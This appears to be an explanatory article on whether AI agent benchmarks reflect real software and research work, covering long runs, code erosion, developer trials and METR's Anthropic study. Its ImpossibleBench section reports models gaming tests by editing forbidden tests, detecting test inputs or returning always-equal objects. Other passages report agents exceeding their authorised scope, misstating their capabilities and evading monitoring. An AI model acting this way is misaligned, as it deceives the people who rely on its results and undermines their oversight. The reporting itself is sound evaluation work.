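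OpenAI added a similar experimental feature to its Codex harness in September 2026. It lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. Access to the old text may not be enough by itself, though. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, task scores didn't improve.

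### Running a vending machine for a year

An agent can also have the information it needs and still lose track of its goal. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests this with a simulated vending machine business, where the agent orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. Each task is easy, so a decline over time should reflect difficulty running the business consistently more than difficulty with any one decision. In the original experiments, performance often got worse over long runs.

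Andon Labs, which created the test, later made it harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the new version, which covers a full simulated year and many millions of tokens of context, with suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent and other disruptions. The headline score is the average of five runs, which makes it more stable but hides whether any single run failed, something an owner would want to know. For example, four runs that end with $10,000 and one that ends with nothing have the same average as five that end with $8,000.

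Newer models don't always do better. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reported that the model did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, or GPT-5.5. In a competitive version that summer, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each ran a simulated vending machine on the same San Francisco street and could e-mail each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Opus 5 ended with the highest average balance, $11,182. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. It may have forgotten its promise or broken it deliberately to win customers, and we can't tell which from the balance.

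*AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, also criticizes business simulations in general because the final outcome reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A low balance may also reflect poor business sense. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy in the single-player version of Vending-Bench 2 could make about $63,000 in the year. It thought models lacked some of the analytical skill needed to do this, even as they got better at staying coherent.

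Agents also stray from the task when the user changes the request partway through. OpenAI acknowledges its earlier models sometimes treated a correction as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It says Astra can accept a correction or answer a side question without dropping the larger task, but gives no measurement of this on its launch page.

### Code that gets harder to change

A programmer who adds one feature after another has to build on earlier design decisions. If the first version of a search tool handles only Python and has Python-specific code throughout, adding five more languages may mean rewriting most of it. A benchmark without follow-up tasks can't detect this problem.

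*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and its own code from the previous stage, but not the tests. It didn't see the earlier conversation either, so compaction can't explain the results.

No model completed every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. This measure is strict because the tests from earlier stages still apply at later ones, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% when only the tests for new requirements were counted, and 66.8% on the features that the requirements explicitly described.

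The researchers also measured the code itself. "Verbosity" is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Complexity here means the number of independent routes through the function, which rises with every "if" and every loop. Suppose a program has ten small functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each, and one large function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines. Each small function has a mass of 12, for a total of 120, and the large one has a mass of 200, so erosion is 200/320, or 62.5%.

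| | Agents' code | 473 open-source Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding code to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 while its complexity rose sevenfold. The model wrote a nearly identical block of code for each of seven options, when one helper function could have handled them all.

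The comparison with people is only approximate. The open-source projects are often large and mature, while the agents wrote small programs, where a single long function has a large effect on the measurement. Orlanski and colleagues found that agents' code eroded five times as fast per step, but each of the agents' steps adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project is a commit that may fix one line. The increase in erosion within the agents' own programs is stronger evidence.

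Telling the agent to avoid wasteful code improved the code's quality from the start. With that prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. But the model passed all the tests at 18 stages instead of 29, and its costs went up. In most cases, the code still got worse with each stage, though GPT-5.4's code improved.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent that can't solve a problem may still find a way to pass its tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by changing the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written requirements. For instance, the requirements might imply an answer of 2 while the test accepts only 3. The agent's instructions were to follow the requirements and, if it found a faulty test, to stop and explain the fault, so any pass counted as cheating.

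On realistic tasks with many files, GPT-5 cheated to pass the tests in 76% of tasks where one expected answer was wrong. When the tests contradicted themselves by demanding two different results, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%. On short, single-file problems with one wrong expected answer, GPT-5 cheated in only 2.9%.

Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the prompt had forbidden. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. They wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, counted the test's calls to a function so that the same input could give two different outputs, or returned an object programmed to count as equal to whatever the test compared it with.

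Longer runs give an agent more chances to cheat. Each time an honest attempt fails, the agent can try again, admit failure or look for a way around the test. If it had an independent 2% chance of choosing the last option at each failure, it would do so at least once in 18% of runs with ten failures and 64% of runs with fifty. Zhong and colleagues saw a smaller effect. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while honest success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

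Lost instructions could make cheating worse, but they don't seem to start it. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, it began before the first compaction.

The prompt can greatly affect how often a model cheats. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one. On larger tasks, a similar tightening of the prompt reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the run and ask for human help worked better on those tasks, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. This option gives the agent a legitimate way to stop, unlike a harness that keeps returning "try again".

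Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but lowered honest performance, since the agent could no longer check its work. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and blocked the edits that Claude models relied on to cheat. An agent could still cheat by writing code that recognised a test. Another model asked to look for cheating caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems but 42–65% on the larger ones.

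Developers and METR reported that in 2026 agents under test acted outside their authorised scope on real systems, partly because they persisted with their tasks. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also reports that Astra made misleading claims about its own capabilities in 4.2% of cases, compared with 12.2% for Sol. This is related to falsely reporting a task as finished, but is measured separately.

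These results come from a developer's own tests, and a model can behave well in the situations its developer thought to include and badly in others. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where the model was told to evade monitoring. A reviewer who relies on that reasoning may therefore miss some of the remaining cheating.

### Better models or better harnesses?

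Letting a model manage its own context can help on long tasks. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) gave models a tool for summarising parts of their history and retrieving the originals later. They compared this with a harness that compacted the history automatically, and used small context limits to imitate longer tasks. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56% on questions about US government finances when it had the tool, and 21% with automatic compaction. The advantage shrank as the limit grew.

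The same tool barely helped Claude Opus 5.5, which used it in only 4% of tasks and scored below the automatic system at small limits. When Opus received a warning that its context was nearly full, it usually gave an answer instead of making room to continue. Devoto and colleagues suspect that training explains GPT's better results, but they don't know how any of the models were trained.

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that training helps. Its method uses reinforcement learning to train a model both to do programming tasks and to write the summaries it will continue from. This raised the score of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, by 6.6 points on one programming benchmark and 4.9 on another. The developers also used the method for the larger GLM-5.2. That model's summaries scored below average in CompAct-Bench, at 52.0%, although there a different model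 had to continue from them.

Changing the harness is a more dependable way to preserve instructions that must last the whole run than waiting for a better summariser, because software can copy a rule word for word every time. The harness can also block access to files that the agent has no reason to change. Neither measure improves the agent's judgement about when to stop or ask for help.

More capable models don't reliably cheat less either. In ImpossibleBench, they generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's figures for Astra suggest that a model can become both more capable and better behaved if its developer trains for both.

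The quality of code over repeated changes depends heavily on the model, but newer models aren't always better. Average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.64 for GPT-5.3 Codex, 0.51 for GPT-5.4 and 0.49 for GPT-5.5. But it rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.75 for Opus 4.6 and 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

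## Do the results carry over to ordinary software and research work?

Most benchmarks and showcase projects give an agent a clear goal and an automatic check, but requests at work are often vague and a colleague has to accept the result. Even when one person saves time, the team may not finish any sooner. Researchers have studied whether the results carry over to ordinary work by timing developers with and without AI, asking software maintainers to review agents' code, and examining AI companies' own records.

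### Timing developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up.

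The models in that trial are now far out of date, so its 19% figure is no guide to current agents. But the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
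|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned for the new trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result is firm evidence of a speed-up. Bowley objects to posts that cite the 18% as a proven productivity gain.

METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial missed the work where developers expected AI to help most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

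Suppose AI cuts the time by 60% on a third of a developer's tasks and by 5% on the rest, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. AI then saves about 23% of the developer's total time. If the developer submits only tasks from the second group, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

Agents also make it harder to record the time spent on each task. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another for an hour has no obvious way to divide that hour between the two. METR is therefore considering other designs, such as short, intensive experiments and fixed tasks that developers can't choose.

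Surveys avoid these problems but again rely on unreliable self-reports. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had changed their speed by a median of three times and the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects speed to overstate value, and people can do a lot of extra work quickly that isn't worth much. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR's first trial measured a slowdown, though in a different group of people.

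### Code that passes the tests but not the review

A project's maintainers decide which changes go into it. They care whether a change works, but also whether it breaks something else and whether they'll understand it in a year.

In March 2026, METR (2026) compared maintainers' review decisions with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, where automated tests check each fix. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 fixes written by AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers didn't know which fixes AI models had written.

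The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although all of them had already been merged into their projects. Reviewers evidently disagree a lot about the final details. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even with that adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The benchmark scores were 24 points higher on average than the adjusted acceptance rates, and 35 points higher than the raw ones. Maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards, and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

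METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas a person would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the faults. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier for the models than a real one. The fixes in METR's sample were also small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average, so the review doesn't show how maintainers would react to thousands of lines from a long run.

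GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'. This may no longer hold, since GPT-5.5's code eroded less than Claude Opus 4.7's in SlopCodeBench. The newest model in the maintainers' review dates from September 2025, so the rejection rate of one half shouldn't be applied to agents of late 2026.

The benchmark scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rates, which METR calls weak evidence. When it counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be chance.

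### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, an update from November 2026, reports how often agents succeed at research tasks that the company's staff give them in their work. Between March and October, the agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

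The rates differed greatly by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives the figures for technical questions and for training environments.

| Type of work | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
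| Writing code for inference, the software that runs finished models | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run has to read logs and report anything unusual, whereas one that writes inference code has to make it fast, compatible with a lot of existing software and reliable when thousands of people use it. A task's length alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can do it, as METR also found on its own tests.

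In *Research acceleration* (2026), the first report in the series, from 6 September, OpenAI explains that it used an AI agent to mark this work. The marking agent classified the sessions, looked for evidence of the real outcome and judged whether the agent doing the work had succeeded. OpenAI grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. According to Naam, OpenAI updated the method for November.

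Leaving out uncertain cases can change the reported success rate a lot. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks, 30 have no clear outcome, and it succeeds at 32 of the other 70. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded.

OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a tenth of its work and coding the rest, it succeeds 30% of the time. If monitoring grows to half, its overall success rate rises to 52%, even though it is no better at either kind of task. Researchers could instead have handed over harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement.

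In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also allows for human help in its claim to have built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that needs correcting can still be useful, but someone has to notice its mistakes. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain errors that take substantial effort to fix.

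OpenAI's staff still value the agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep the agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The choices were hypothetical, and the respondents build the product.

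### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from such records that benchmarks are badly misleading. Using charts from both companies, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks around nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI.

For comparison, Naam uses a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This gives a horizon of about six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its figure. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

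Several things could explain the gap even if the benchmarks are right. One is that people at work give models tasks that are ambiguous, impossible or blocked by a broken tool, which a benchmark designer would remove. Naam has already raised OpenAI's number to allow for such tasks, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions much.

A rough calculation with the S-shaped curve from METR's method shows how sensitive the result is. It treats OpenAI's two ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a doubling scale.

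| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last figure happens to match Naam's, although he adjusted upward and this calculation makes no adjustment. If one task in ten had no solution, an agent that could do 80% of the solvable tasks would complete only 72% of all tasks. Correcting for that would double the October 80% horizon to about 32 minutes but raise the 50% horizon by only a third, to three hours. Unsolvable tasks therefore distort the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon, but they would have to be far more common than one in ten to explain a 33-fold gap.

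Expert speed could explain more of the gap, because insiders might be up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR times, and OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time its own researchers would need. If the full tenfold difference applied, the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold for OpenAI and from 41-fold to about fourfold for Google. If the difference were only threefold, OpenAI's agents would still fall short of the benchmark by a factor of 11.

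The estimates on both sides are also shaky. Naam's benchmark horizons come from a rule of thumb, not from tests of the agents, and a five-point error in the index would double or halve them. OpenAI's task lengths come from a classifier, not from timing a person on each task. If it labels one-hour jobs as two-hour jobs, the company's horizons will be twice as long as they should be.

Still, these corrections would all have to be large and in the same direction to close the gap. Naam is right that a manager shouldn't assume a model can be left unsupervised on a job of several hours just because its benchmark horizon is that long.

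His claim about the trend is weaker. If experts are always ten times faster than newcomers, that difference affects the level of the horizon but not how fast it grows, so it can't explain a widening gap. A change in what researchers delegate could explain it. Naam's comparison also covers only four months, and Google has published figures for only one period, which can't show a trend.

The trend also depends on which success rate is used. In the calculation above, the 80% horizon hardly changes between March and October, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is not far from the 3.6 months in METR's latest estimate. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures should carry less weight, because they come from extending a line from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

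### Six days with an open research question

None of the tasks so far required an agent to decide what was worth studying. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test by Peter Kirgis and colleagues that did. They asked the researchers who had written two AI papers to write down their main research questions. They then gave those questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. Because the papers weren't yet public, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or looked them up.

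The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them quickly after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and made no major changes of direction after that. Both finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to use it.

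The agents also reviewed their own drafts and identified many of the problems that the authors later raised. But they responded mainly by adding caveats to their existing results, whereas a person given the same criticism might have run a better experiment or started again. The agents apparently found it easier to recognise a weak result than to work out what to do about it.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred their own approach. The logs are therefore better evidence than the verdicts, because unspent budgets and ignored limits on paper length don't depend on a reviewer's taste.

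The finding agrees with what people at OpenAI report. Researchers who worked on the later stages of training credited all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people. Those who worked on the initial training gave different accounts of the two models, and some described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One of them said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae.

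### More activity or more progress?

When agents speed up only part of a project, the whole project speeds up by less. Suppose half the time on a research project goes to writing code and the other half to waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If agents make the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its original time. That makes it about 1.85 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

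Activity at OpenAI has increased. By mid-August, its research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. The number of experiments per active researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI started counting in January 2025. Staff also posted fewer questions in a main technical support channel, and one team stopped holding office hours to help with failed experiments. But OpenAI points out that its computing power has grown a lot since 2025, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

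More experiments matter only if they make the models improve faster. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's own figure for all leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The 17% difference can't show whether progress has sped up, because the two versions use different benchmarks and OpenAI says its models score higher on its own version.

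### METR inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR compared the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including several unreleased ones. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Allowing for uncertainty that the interval doesn't include, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true value were 1.3 or 3.

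METR is confident that the change didn't come from training compute growing faster. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considers that number very uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Part of the case is that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, as Rodriguez notes in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR thinks they are unlikely to have sustained it for a year.

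Staff estimates point the same way, but METR puts little weight on them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The developers in the 2025 trial misjudged even whether AI saved them time. METR's (2026) review of an earlier Anthropic risk report criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

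The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently, attributing part of the recent gain to a one-time jump. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. Suppose progress used to be 10 points a year and was 19 points over the past year. If five of those points came from the jump, the remaining 14 are only 1.4 times the old rate, and 1.4 is the ratio Ord estimates for Anthropic. With so few models on each side of October 2025, it is hard to tell whether the rate of progress increased or ability jumped once.

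Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. Karthik Tadepalli, another economist, checked public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it.

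METR also cautions that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. It adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look more remarkable than it was.

Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. That may be true, but readers can't check the main reasons, because they are in the parts Anthropic removed.

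Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a story of accelerating progress might appeal to investors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR takes no payment for such work, although the companies give it access and free use of their models. It also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

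In August Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than twofold, but Rodriguez writes that the company has since accepted, in its latest filing for the share sale, that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one. Anthropic bases this partly on models it expects to build.

AI might double the pace of progress even if agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of a few minutes, because people can pick out the attempts that work. METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. One researcher told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Used this way, an agent needs only one good attempt among several, as in pass@k, and a person to recognise it. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success, four independent attempts would produce at least one success 82% of the time. A researcher who can recognise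 the good attempt gets a lot out of such an agent, even though nobody could safely leave it to work alone.
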